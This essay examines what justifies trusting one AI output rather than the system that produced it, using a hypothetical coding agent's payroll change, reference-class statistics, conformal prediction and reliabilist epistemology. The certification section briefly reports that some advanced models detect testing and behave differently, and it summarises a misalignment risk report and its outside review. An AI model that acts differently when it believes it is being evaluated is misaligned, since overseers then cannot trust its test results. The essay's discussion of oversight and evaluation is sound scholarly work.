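# What justifies an overseer's trust in one AI output at one moment

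## How does trusting one output differ from trusting the system that produced it?

People who work with AI often have to decide whether to accept something an AI system has produced, such as a diagnosis, a proof or a change to a program. Companies and regulators mostly examine the systems, by measuring their performance over many cases. Whether good results over many cases are a good reason to accept the next one is an old problem in philosophy and statistics, and it has become a practical one as AI systems have taken on work in hospitals, offices and software firms. An *output* is one answer, recommendation, artefact or proposed action that an AI system produces on one occasion. An *overseer* is a person with the authority to accept an output, reject it or check it further.

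In a hypothetical case, a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little step-by-step direction. Before adopting it, the company tested the agent on 1,000 tasks, and it got 970 right. One Thursday afternoon, the agent proposes moving employees' bank details from one large table in the payroll database into a separate table. The pay run starts on Friday morning. The overseer, a database administrator, must decide whether to allow the change.

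### Deploying the agent and accepting the change

The company has already judged the agent good enough to deploy, but the administrator still has to judge whether to act on this change now. She could reject a change from an agent that is good enough to deploy, or accept one from an agent that isn't.

If the agent's 3% failure rate holds up in daily work, a company that reviews 200 of its changes a month can expect about six bad ones. Deploying the agent is a sound decision if reviewers catch most of those and repairs are cheap. But the company can't tell from the failure rate which changes are bad. If the administrator notices that the pay-run program still looks for bank details in the old table, she should reject the change, but the company was still right to deploy the agent.

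A much worse agent might get 600 of 1,000 tasks right, and the company should not deploy it. Yet this agent might propose a four-line change. If the administrator reads all four lines, runs them on a copy of the database and finds that every employee's pay comes out the same to the cent, she has good reason to accept that change, whatever she thinks of the agent.

Deciding whether to deploy a system and deciding whether to accept one of its outputs call for different evidence. Deployment is a policy whose benefits and harms add up over all future cases, so an average is the right kind of evidence for it. The administrator is deciding about one change, and the 970 successes may include very few tasks like it. *System-level certification* is any approval of a whole system based on tests, audits or a track record over many cases. The company's trial is a small, in-house example.

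Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose results regularly agree with those of human oncologists, but which then tells one patient with cancer that they are healthy. The system still counts as reliable under computational reliabilism, the view that people may believe an algorithm's results when it yields good results more often than not. Durán and Pozzi treat this as a difficulty for the view and ask whether physicians may keep relying on the system after the error. A narrower difficulty is that the physician who passed on the wrong result correctly believed the system was reliable, but that belief did not help this patient.

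### Warranted trust and lucky trust

Reliance is acting on an output, whatever one's attitude to it. Trust is the attitude of an overseer who expects the output to be right and is ready to act on that expectation. An administrator who doubts a change but approves it because her manager ordered it is relying on the output without trusting it. If she thinks the change is sound but holds it back until after payday, she trusts the output but is not yet relying on it.

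*Warranted trust* in an output is trust that rests on good grounds, whether or not the output proves right. Suppose the administrator reads the change, tests it on a fresh copy of the database, confirms that last night's backup works and approves. The change then corrupts forty records because the live server has a fault that nobody could have known about. Her trust was still warranted, because her checks gave her good grounds for it. Now suppose a colleague approves a similar change without reading it, because the agent's summary is well written and he wants to go home. His trust is unwarranted even if the change runs perfectly.

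Counting good outcomes therefore cannot measure whether trust was warranted. Experiments on human-AI work often define appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) object that a user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence or because cues in the interface encouraged deference, and that this measure does not distinguish the two cases. They propose examining the relation between a particular user and a particular output. They argue that reliance is warranted only if the system meets three conditions, none of which can substitute for another. It must make the limits of its competence visible, let users inspect and contest the basis of an output, and treat users and affected communities as people whose knowledge counts.

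That seems too strong. The administrator who tested the four-line change had excellent grounds for accepting it, even if the agent never described its limits or asked her anything. The requirements seem better read as a list of things whose absence matters when an overseer cannot run such a test herself. Even the last requirement, which sounds more like a matter of justice, affects the evidence she has. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores allegations of child mistreatment to help staff decide whether to investigate. The staff also consider information the tool cannot access, such as whether parents in a custody battle have repeatedly reported each other. When the user holds part of the evidence, a system that gives her no way to add it leaves her with worse grounds for trusting its output.

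### Whether machines can be trusted or only relied on

Many accounts treat trust as reliance plus some "extra factor", as Durán and Pozzi explain in their survey. A friend who gives away my secret has betrayed me, whereas it would be odd to feel betrayed by a car that will not start. The accounts disagree about what the extra factor is. On an affective account it is goodwill: my friend keeps the secret because she cares about me. On a normative account I hold that she *ought* to keep it, and I may blame her if she does not. Since an AI system has no goodwill and cannot bear blame, critics such as Ryan and Hatherley conclude that people can rely on it but cannot trust it.

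Some defenders of trust in AI answer their critics by ascribing a minimal kind of agency to the systems. Others hold that the trust is really placed in the designers and developers. A rational-choice account drops the moral element, so that to trust someone is to judge it likely enough that they will do what one expects of them. An AI system can easily meet that standard. The critics reply that this account describes reliance rather than trust, because it does not explain betrayal.

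Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, side with the critics. They define moral trust as an expectation that someone will do the right thing for the right reasons, and say that an AI system cannot recognise reasons as right or wrong. They think reliability is enough for good decisions and that developers should communicate it, for instance with an F1 score, which combines the share of a system's positive findings that were correct with the share of true cases it found. But an F1 score summarises performance over a whole test set, so it would help the company choose an agent but would be the same for every change the administrator reviews. Dorsch and Deroy also ask for a machine analogue of metacognition, the ability to evaluate the quality of one's own information and regulate what one does next. That evaluation could in principle differ from one output to another.

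For a single output, the dispute matters less than its intensity suggests. An overseer who trusts a change to a database expects it to be correct and fit to act on. She doesn't attribute motives to it, since it has none. A reader who wants to keep "trust" for people can replace "warranted trust" with "warranted reliance" and lose little. But the moral accounts are right that being "fit to act on" can require more than being "probably correct". Durán and Pozzi cite a neural network that researchers reported could identify criminals from photographs of faces with about 95% accuracy. A judge who sentenced someone based on its output would violate that person's rights no matter how accurate the network was.

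### Trust as the absence of monitoring

Another account defines trust by what the trusting person does, without reference to goodwill. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) draw on a long-standing philosophical idea that to trust someone is to rely on them without supervising them. In the full form of this trust, which they call paradigmatic trust, a person relies on a system with little or no monitoring because they believe it is trustworthy. Monitoring covers everything a user does to validate a result, including discussing it with colleagues.

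They illustrate the account with four physicians who use the same medical AI:

| Physician | Grounds for believing the AI trustworthy | Checks its results? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained user | Long use, knowledge of its error patterns, talks with its engineers | Hardly |
| Careful user | Good grounds, but only for the AI under supervision | Yes |
| Enthusiast | Colleagues' superficial praise, a pleasant interface | Hardly |
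| Newcomer | None so far | Yes |

Only the trained user's trust is both full and well grounded. The enthusiast behaves the same way but lacks the grounds. The careful user may know the system as well as the trained user does, but on this account she trusts it less because she checks its outputs.

Evidence about an output can replace trust in the system instead of building it. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The AI is more accurate on average than physicians with his level of experience, which gives him a reason to defer. But he looks at a display of the pixels that contributed most to the AI's answer and finds that they lie far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. He has monitored the AI closely, and evidence about this one image has replaced trust in the AI as the basis for his decision. Likewise, if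 the administrator can use her copy of the database to establish for herself that the change is sound, she may not need to trust the agent at all.

Distinguishing trust in a system from trust in its output resolves part of the puzzle. An administrator who tests an agent's change withholds trust from the agent, in Ferrario and Loi's sense. If the test goes well, she trusts the change because of the test. An overseer can therefore monitor a system closely and still have warranted trust in what it produced.

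No check removes the need for trust completely. The administrator's test depends on a faithful copy, on the script that compares the two payrolls, and on the underlying database software. Durán and Pozzi describe the same problem for explanations of AI systems. A second program that explains the first may itself be biased or faulty, and a third program used to check the second may be too. An overseer can stop at something people can examine directly, or accept some program in the chain without further proof.

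Checking is still useful despite the regress, because it can greatly reduce what the overseer has to take on trust. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 3% of the agent's changes are faulty, and that the administrator's test misses one faulty change in twenty and passes every sound one. Out of 10,000 changes, 300 are faulty, and 15 of those pass along with the 9,700 sound ones. The fault rate is therefore about 1.5 in 1,000 among changes that pass, compared with 30 in 1,000 among all changes. The administrator now has to trust her estimate of how often the test misses a fault, and she may know her own test far better than she knows the agent. The gain is smaller if the test tends to miss the same kinds of faults that the agent makes, for example because the agent wrote the test.

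Most people affected by an AI output cannot check it or the system that produced it. The employees waiting for their pay never see the change, and a patient cannot inspect the image classifier. Ferrario and Loi argue that such people should direct any trust at the pair made up of the AI and its user. The public can reasonably trust this pair when it has reason to think the user does not trust the AI completely. The administrator's checking lowers her own trust in the agent, and so helps justify the employees' trust in the pair.

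### What approval of a whole system consists of

System-level certification currently draws on several kinds of work. Developers and outside groups run benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. Auditors examine how a developer built and tested a system. Conformity assessment is a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The European Union's AI Act will require it for systems classed as high-risk from December 2027 at the earliest, along with duties for the people who oversee them. Independent certification, in which an outside body attests that a system meets a published standard, is common in food safety and cybersecurity but still mostly a proposal for AI.

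Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue for system-level approval on economic grounds in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. Buyers cannot tell a carefully built system from a careless one with the same marketing, so they discount every developer's claims, and careful developers earn nothing for their care. A credible certificate would let buyers, investors and regulators tell the two apart. System-level approval is useful because it keeps poor systems out, lets a company compare candidates, and gives an overseer a starting estimate before she has looked at anything.

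Papakonstantinou and colleagues also list weaknesses in current practice. Evaluators mostly test a model in isolation, without the workplace around it. Some advanced models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A test before release covers only one moment, but users and their inputs keep changing. They propose certifying real-world outcomes over time. That would address much of their criticism, but the administrator would still have an average, though a more relevant one.

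Such an approval can take a lot of work and still end in a best guess about the risk, as a case from 2026 shows. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out eight claims to support its assessment of misalignment, the danger that its models might pursue aims their developers did not intend. Two of the claims were that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside opinion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or training, but they called the report "far from adequate for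 confidently ruling out misalignment".

Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. In a separate and deeper study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR for part of the assessment. Approval of a whole system therefore still leaves something to be taken on trust, as the administrator's test does.

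None of this directly shows whether a particular piece of code written by one of these models is correct. The verdict covers catastrophic risk rather than everyday error, and it concerns the models as they stood in July. A verdict on catastrophic risk can also rest on a safeguard that was not working at the time. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic retroactively revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risks after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter.

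Anthropic's case also depends partly on how people handle single outputs. One of its eight claims is that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm, and the measures it lists for blocking harmful actions include reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to code). A reviewer who approved these changes without checking them, because the model had a low risk rating, would remove one of the safeguards that the rating depends on.

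## What does a system's test record say about this output?

The administrator who has to decide about the payroll change knows that the agent got 30 of its 1,000 trial tasks wrong, but that 3% error rate combines two kinds of work. Nine hundred of the tasks were routine, such as correcting a report or adding a missing entry, and the agent got 9 of them (1%) wrong. The other 100 were structural changes, which alter how a database arranges its tables, and it got 21 of them (21%) wrong. Using 3% as the probability that the payroll change is wrong would therefore overstate the risk threefold if the change is routine and understate it sevenfold if it is structural.

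Moving bank details into a separate table is a structural change, so 21% is a better starting estimate for it than 3%. The 3% depends on the mix of tasks. In a month when half the work is structural, the same agent would have an error rate of 11%.

The administrator can narrow the comparison further, to the eight structural tasks that were nearly identical to the change in front of her. Each moved a few columns of personal data out of a large table into a new one, and the agent got all eight right. But an agent that fails at such tasks 31% of the time would still get eight in a row right about once in twenty tries. The last column of the table gives the highest error rate consistent with the results for each set of tasks. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing so few errors would be less than 5%.

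| Tasks counted | Number | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 4% |
| Routine tasks | 900 | 9 | 1% | 1.7% |
| Structural changes | 100 | 21 | 21% | 29% |
| Near-identical changes | 8 | 0 | 0% | 31% |

The near-identical changes have the lowest observed error rate and the highest upper bound. The company would have needed 99 such tasks without an error to bring that bound below 3%. Each time the administrator narrows the comparison, the evidence becomes more relevant to her case, but there is less of it.

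### The reference class problem

A *reference class* is the set of cases whose success rate someone uses to judge a single case. Every case belongs to many sets, often with different success rates, and there is no general rule for choosing the right one. The payroll change is structural, but it also alters pay data, is fewer than fifty lines long, and was proposed on a Thursday.

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, when he wrote that any individual thing belongs to "an indefinite number of different classes". Stern (2010) quotes him in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* to explain why good statistical models often disagree about the same patient. Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models for predicting deaths in intensive care to 11,320 patients. The models were about equally accurate overall, and their average predictions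 differed by only one percentage point. Yet for 39% of patients, the two estimates of the risk of death differed by more than ten points, and for about half of those by more than twenty. The models used largely different risk factors, so they placed the same patient in different classes.

Stern uses an example of six patients, three of whom will die, to show that the disagreement need not come from a mistake. A method sorts the patients into a high-risk group of three, two of whom die, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom dies. Nine methods can do this with identical accuracy, and each patient who will die is in the low-risk group under three of them. Accuracy over the six gives no reason to prefer one method to another, so it can't settle which group a given patient belongs in.

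Using everything known about a case leaves no past cases from which to estimate a rate. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) gives the example of Alice, whose insurer wants to know how likely she is to die within a year. The insurer can look up the death rate among women of her age with her blood pressure. It could add her weight, job, marital status and vaccination history, and each choice would give a different figure. If it adds every detail, Alice is the only person left in the class, and nobody has yet observed whether she dies.

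*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistical evidence in law, proposes another response, which is to choose the reference class by statistical model selection. These methods give a classification a better score for fitting the record and a worse one for each class it adds. On the agent's record, separating routine tasks from structural changes scores clearly better under the usual criteria. Separating off the eight near-identical tasks scores slightly better under the Akaike information criterion, but not under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra classes more heavily. So model selection rules out the 3% but doesn't settle whether the administrator should treat the eight tasks that most resemble her case as a separate class.

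Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability comes from a prediction method, which consists of a simplified description of the case and a rule that turns the description into a number. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They had presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up how often such women develop the disease. Other doctors could have described her differently. Even someone who rejects Höltgen's account and believes that each patient has one true risk has the practical problem of choosing a description, because we can't tell from the data which one captures that risk.

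Good calibration does not remove the problem either. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the cases to which it gives a 20% chance of error turn out to be errors. Höltgen shows that calibration lets people predict how many events in a set will occur, which is enough to plan a budget or a betting strategy, but not which ones. Past calibration is also a guide only to similar sets of cases. If a model's predictions are off by 20 points on average over a whole population, fewer than 0.4% of samples of 500 will make it look accurate to within 5 points. A sample of that size therefore protects well against a misleading result, but only if the tested and future cases come from the same population. A test made up mostly of routine tasks offers no such protection for structural changes. *Does calibration mean what they say it means (2024)* argues that reading a calibrated score as one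 individual's probability presumes a solution to the reference class problem.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Statisticians have made the problem precise by asking what anyone can guarantee about the next case without assumptions about how the data arise. The main tool is *conformal prediction*, which surrounds a model's prediction with a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

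1. Divide the records of past patients into two groups.
2. Fit any prediction model to the first group.
3. Use the model to predict the outcome of each patient in the second group, and note the size of each error.
4. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and pick the one at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. Here $n$ is the number of patients in the second group and $\alpha$ is the share of misses the doctor will tolerate.
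5. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 patients in the second group and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the doctor picks the 95th smallest error. If that error is 4 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg, the doctor tells the patient to expect a fall of 8 to 16 mmHg.

The method works because, if the new patient is like the old ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 errors. It therefore has a 95% chance of landing in the first 95 places, and whenever it does, the range contains the true outcome. The guarantee holds even if the model is very poor, although the ranges will be wide. It requires only that the data be *exchangeable*, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. This requirement can fail when conditions have changed since the hospital collected its records.

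The guarantee is an average over patients. Writing $X$ for what the doctor knows about the new patient, $Y$ for the outcome and $C(X)$ for the reported range, *marginal coverage* means

$$P\{Y \in C(X)\} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where the probability runs over all the patients who might walk in. *Conditional coverage* means

$$P\{Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\} \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x,$$

so that the guarantee holds for patients with any particular age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's ranges can have 95% marginal coverage and be wrong for every patient under 25. If such patients make up 5% of the clinic's population and the ranges are right for everyone else, the average is exactly 95%. A 24-year-old gains nothing from the accuracy of the predictions for older patients.

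The patient wants conditional coverage, but no method can usefully guarantee it without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate a result of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman: if a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data, its ranges have infinite expected length at almost every $x$ that has zero probability of recurring exactly. When doctors record continuous quantities such as weight, no past patient matches the new one exactly. The outcome could in principle jump at exactly this combination of values, and the records cannot rule that out. A method that must allow for every such jump can only report a range so wide that it excludes nothing.

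A weaker demand seems reasonable. The doctor might ask for 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients and accept that smaller groups may fare worse. Ranges with 99.5% marginal coverage meet this demand. They miss for only 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss falls within one subgroup of 10%, the miss rate there is 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that any method that protects every such subgroup must produce ranges about as long as these. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5% range is about 43% longer than a 95% range. To protect every subgroup of 1%, the doctor would need 99.95% ranges.

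An average still implies something about single cases. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) gives a bound that requires no assumptions about the distribution of the data. If average coverage is at least $1-\alpha$, then for any fraction $\delta$, at least $1-\delta$ of inputs have coverage of at least $1-\alpha/\delta$. For example, with 95% average coverage, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more. Otherwise, more than a tenth of inputs would have miss rates above 50%, and they alone would push the overall miss rate above 5%.

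By the same arithmetic, the agent's overall error rate of 3% implies that at most a tenth of its tasks carry an error risk of 30% or more. Structural changes made up a tenth of the trial and had a 21% error rate, which is well within that limit. The overall rate is therefore compatible with a record as uneven as the agent's, or even more uneven.

Colombo also gives a tighter bound for methods whose coverage varies little between inputs. On four datasets, covering images, forest types, crime rates and aircraft wing noise, the estimated variance of coverage was mostly around 0.01. If the true variance is 0.01, 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 65%. That is better than 50%, but a patient who heard "95%" would probably not expect coverage as low as 65%, and the remaining 10% of inputs could have any coverage.

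### Chosen groups and similar cases

These results rule out any easy way to protect every possible subgroup, but a doctor who names a few groups in advance can do much better. She could sort patients into fixed bins, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, and run the conformal procedure separately in each. Reviewing such methods in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, Lee and Ren (2025) note that each bin needs enough observations to produce a useful range. Under the formula in the fourth step, if a bin has fewer than 19 past cases, the required position lies beyond the end of the list and the 95% range is infinite. Eight near-identical cases would therefore also be too few for this method.

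Recent work has made the groups more flexible. In simulations with four overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization (2026)* found that its own method and an earlier one both achieved accurate coverage within each group, while the standard split method did worse. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries (2026)* develops nearly conditional guarantees for more complex data, arguing that clinical decisions often require validity for an individual or cluster. But someone still has to choose the groups. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups (2026)* describes equal coverage across predefined groups as a "pragmatic compromise". Such groups usually follow features that people already regard as sensitive. A company that never thought to separate structural changes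 from routine ones would get no protection for the structural changes.

Barber and colleagues also consider choosing by similarity, requiring 95% coverage among patients whose recorded features are close to the new patient's. Their procedure finds the range required for every sufficiently large neighbourhood that contains the new patient and reports the widest. If the doctor records more than about twice as many features as there are past patients, protecting every neighbourhood requires ranges as wide as protecting every subgroup does. With few features and many patients, the ranges can come close to the shortest possible for a method of this kind. Recording more features makes the guarantee more specific to the individual, but it also increases the amount of data needed to keep the guarantee informative.

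Lee and Ren drop the requirement that every neighbourhood be safe. They treat the miss rate as varying from case to case and control its overall size, in their main version by bounding the average of its square. Squaring gives large local miss rates extra weight, so many good neighbourhoods can't easily offset a disastrous one. The guarantee is exact for a finite amount of data and needs no assumptions about how the outcomes are distributed. It ensures that local miss rates are small in most places, but the patient at hand could still be an exception.

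This work is useful to an overseer because it shows that someone has to decide which differences between cases matter before looking at the case in question. That decision requires knowledge of the subject. A database specialist, for example, knows that changing a table's structure is riskier than correcting a typing error, and that the day of the week probably doesn't matter.

### Two models that disagree about one case

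Roth and colleagues show that if two equally accurate models often give very different risks for the same case, the disagreements can be resolved, as long as the parties agree on the data. Until they are resolved, acting on either model's risk can seem arbitrary.

Suppose two models estimate how likely each of the agent's changes is to be faulty (the figures here are invented). The company collects the changes on which the estimates differ by more than five points and splits them by which model's estimate is higher. The larger group has 250 changes, for which Model A's estimates average 24% and Model B's average 10%. The company then checks the outcomes and finds that 55 of the 250, or 22%, were faulty. Model B was clearly wrong about this group, so the company raises Model B's estimates there by 12 points. This makes Model B more accurate overall, and the company can then compare the two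 models again.

Each round reduces the squared error of at least one model, and squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must stop after a limited number of rounds. It stops when the two models nearly agree on nearly all cases. The amount of data needed depends on how closely the parties want the models to agree. Unlike with methods that rely on neighbourhoods, it doesn't grow with the detail in which the parties describe each case.

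The procedure guarantees agreement, but forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Roth and colleagues imagine a place where it rains on half of all days. Perhaps every day has a 50% chance of rain, or perhaps God chose the rainy days before the beginning of time, so that each day's chance was always either 0% or 100%. Nobody can use records of past rain to tell which is true. Two forecasters who both say 50% every day agree, but in the second case they are wrong about the chance of rain every day.

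Roth and colleagues also consider an objection on behalf of a person they call Kasey, who is among the 1% of people the models disagree about. They concede that they can say nothing about his true probability. They can promise only that few people are in his position, so an institution can send such cases to a panel of experts or give the person the benefit of the doubt. This is sensible advice for an overseer too, since disagreement between good models is an easy way to find outputs that need a closer look. But rarity is less reassuring when the rare cases are also the risky ones. The eight near-identical changes were 0.8% of the agent's trial, so two models could agree on 99% of tasks and still disagree about every change like the one now before the administrator.

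### Reliability over which range of cases?

Philosophers faced the same problem in the theory of knowledge. In 1979, Alvin Goldman proposed *process reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. A person with good eyesight who sees a dog in daylight is justified in believing that a dog is there, even if she can't explain how vision works. The view is attractive for AI because few users can explain how a neural network reaches its results.

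But any case of belief formation is an instance of many processes. The administrator who accepts the agent's change is at the same time believing a computer, believing this agent, and believing this agent about a structural change. These processes have different success rates, and the theory needs a rule for which one counts. This is the *generality problem*, which closely resembles the reference class problem.

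Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, concludes that when people simply believe what an AI system reports, whether they are justified depends on its reliability over a smaller range of cases than all possible inputs. Almost every such system is unreliable over all possible inputs. One image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions, but when researchers rotated the vehicles, it misclassified 97% of the possible poses. It labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough and a motor scooter doing a wheelie a parachute. Yet it seems wrong to conclude that nobody can ever be justified in believing a classifier about a bus standing upright on the road.

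Buijsman limits the range of cases in two ways. The cases must have similar inputs, which differ from the actual one only by modest and plausible changes. A program that classified faces by gender was about 99% accurate for white men and 65.3% for the group it served worst. On Buijsman's account, a user can be justified in believing its result for a white man's face but not for someone else's. The cases must also have similar contents. Image classifiers tend to be good at recognising hammers and bad at recognising screens and printers, so a user who reads "hammer" should ask how the system does with hammers, including the ones it failed to recognise and the other objects it labelled as hammers.

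For the payroll change, similar inputs would be requests to reorganise similar tables. Similar contents would be cases where the agent reported that a move was safe, or should have reported this but did not. Both limits are reasons not to rely on the 3%.

The rival approach keeps the whole range and defines the process more narrowly. The process would then be "believing this classifier about upright vehicles", which would be highly reliable across all its instances. Buijsman replies that most existing theories of how to define a process don't allow this, because they define it by what happens in the believer's mind or by the evidence the believer uses. A user who sees only the word "bus" on a screen thinks the same way and has the same evidence whether the bus was upright or overturned, so on these theories the process is the same.

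James Beebe's theory permits finer definitions, because it divides a process by every factor that affects its success rate. Buijsman objects, following Dutant and Olsson, that the division then never stops. For example, someone might multiply two numbers by adding them. This method usually fails, but it works for two times two. If success rates alone decide where to divide, "adding in order to multiply two by two" becomes a separate, reliable process. Eventually every process contains only successes or only failures, and calling one reliable just repeats that its results were true. A company that divided its trial this way would have 970 classes of successes and 30 of failures, and would have learned nothing about the next task. Buijsman therefore insists that the range be reasonably large and that people choose it without looking at where the process succeeds.

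The main objection to measuring reliability locally comes from a thought experiment by Henderson and Horgan. In a certain region, most things that look like barns are only painted fronts, but every yellow building happens to be a real barn. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, so she now believes that every yellow building is a barn, and in this region she is always right. Athena has years of experience with barns, but the fronts often fool her. Fortuna is more reliable locally, yet most people feel that Athena's beliefs are the justified ones.

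Buijsman answers that reliability has to be non-accidental. A classifier trained on thousands of white men's faces is reliable about such faces because of its training, whereas Fortuna's rule works by luck. He also defines the range of similar cases by resemblance to the actual input, not by geography. A red barn differs only slightly from a yellow one, so the range includes both, and Fortuna's rule fails within it. Athena's case is harder for him. If the region is so large and varied that it fills the whole range, he accepts that her beliefs are unjustified, though she may not be to blame for holding them.

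Buijsman's answer to Fortuna is convincing. An agent could have the same eight successes because it is competent at moving columns between tables or because all eight tables lacked some feature that usually makes it fail. But Buijsman gives no full account of when reliability is non-accidental, and on the size of the range he says only that it should be neither too large nor too small. The administrator faces the same trade-off between relevance and quantity of evidence. A belief can also meet Buijsman's standard without the believer knowing it. An overseer who must answer for her decision needs some reason to think that the agent is reliable over the right range, and most overseers cannot gather that evidence themselves.

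### Certification for those who can check little else

The best defence of system-level certification starts from that last difficulty. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, build on computational reliabilism, the view that Durán and Pozzi questioned with their example of a missed cancer. Durán and Formanek, who proposed the view, listed four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation methods, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Schmidt and Blatt observe that most users and most people affected by a system can assess none of these, and cannot easily tell which individual experts to believe. They need institutions that apply public standards under the scrutiny of other experts, and a certificate from such an institution is the most important resource most of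 them have.

The average behind a certificate is the right number for someone who knows very little about the case. An employee who knows only that the agent changed something in the payroll database cannot tell whether the change was routine or structural. If the company's daily work has the same mix of tasks as the trial, 3% is her best estimate. The administrator knows that the change is structural, so 3% is no longer a reasonable estimate for her.

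In revising computational reliabilism, Schmidt and Blatt argue that reliability belongs to the whole process by which a person forms a belief, not to the computer alone. When a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may have no doubt that there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. One of them may therefore be forming beliefs reliably while the other is not, even though both see the same output. Certifiers should therefore examine users' training as well as the machine. They also need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the main design choices and components, the problems the developers foresee in particular uses, and what they have done about those problems.

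The main example is a rescue robot that draws a map of radiation in a building, which a police officer might use to investigate a suspected bomb laboratory. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, not for rooms where radioactive material has contaminated the surroundings, and it can miss alpha or beta radiation masked by gamma rays. An officer who doesn't know these limits may form false beliefs from a certified map, which could be very dangerous. Certified training can teach the officer the limits, but only someone on the scene can work out whether this laboratory contains a spill, and the certificate is of little use for this room until someone does.

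So the defence succeeds, provided the certificate is specific enough for a user to find the present case in it. Certifiers can often meet that condition with little extra work. The company already had the results of all 1,000 tasks, so it could have reported failure rates of 1% for routine work and 21% for structural changes without running more tests. It could also have stated that it had tried only eight changes of the kind now on the administrator's screen. She would then know, before reading the code, that about one in five structural changes had failed and that eight successes were too few to treat this one as an exception. She would still have only a rate, and whether any rate could be enough by itself is a separate question.

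## Is a high success rate enough, or is evidence about this very output needed?

Suppose the company replaces its agent with a better one. The new agent has moved columns between tables many thousands of times and got 99% of those changes right, so the administrator now knows the success rate for exactly this kind of task. She hasn't read the change in front of her, and the 99% is her only reason to accept it.

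Another company uses a weaker agent, which gets only 80% of such changes right, but its administrator first tries each change on a copy of the database. Like the test described earlier, her test passes every sound change and one in twenty faulty ones. Out of 100 changes, 80 sound ones and one faulty one pass, so a change that passes has an 80 in 81 chance of being sound, or 98.8%. The untested change from the strong agent is therefore slightly more likely to be sound than the tested change from the weak one. Yet only the administrator who ran a test seems to have learned anything about the particular change on her screen. Philosophers and legal scholars have argued about cases like this for decades.

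### Lottery tickets and buses

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes someone who holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and hasn't yet heard the result of the draw. It seems wrong to say that she knows she has lost, even if she has. In a second case, her ticket had a one-in-a-thousand chance, and she reads in the newspaper that other numbers won. Newspapers occasionally misprint results, but rarely enough that the chance she has won is again one in a million. Most people would say that in this case she knows she has lost. Her chance of being wrong is the same in both cases, so something else must explain the difference.

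Courts seem to draw the same distinction. In 1941, a bus forced a driver in Massachusetts into a parked car and did not stop. Only one company ran a bus line on that street, so the bus probably belonged to that company. Civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than false, but the trial court refused to hold the company liable, and the state's highest court agreed. Smith uses the case in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* to introduce a puzzle that legal scholars have built on it. In the puzzle, the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses in a town, and an unidentified bus causes an accident. Most people think a court should not find the company liable on that evidence alone. But a court may well find the company liable if a witness who is right 70% of the time says that the bus was blue.

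In a criminal version, 1,000 people attend a stadium event, but only ten bought tickets. John was in the crowd, so there is a 99% chance that he sneaked in, yet convicting him on that basis seems outrageous. The administrator has the same kind of evidence about the untested change, knowing only that it belongs to a group of changes of which 99% are sound.

### Would she have accepted it if it were faulty?

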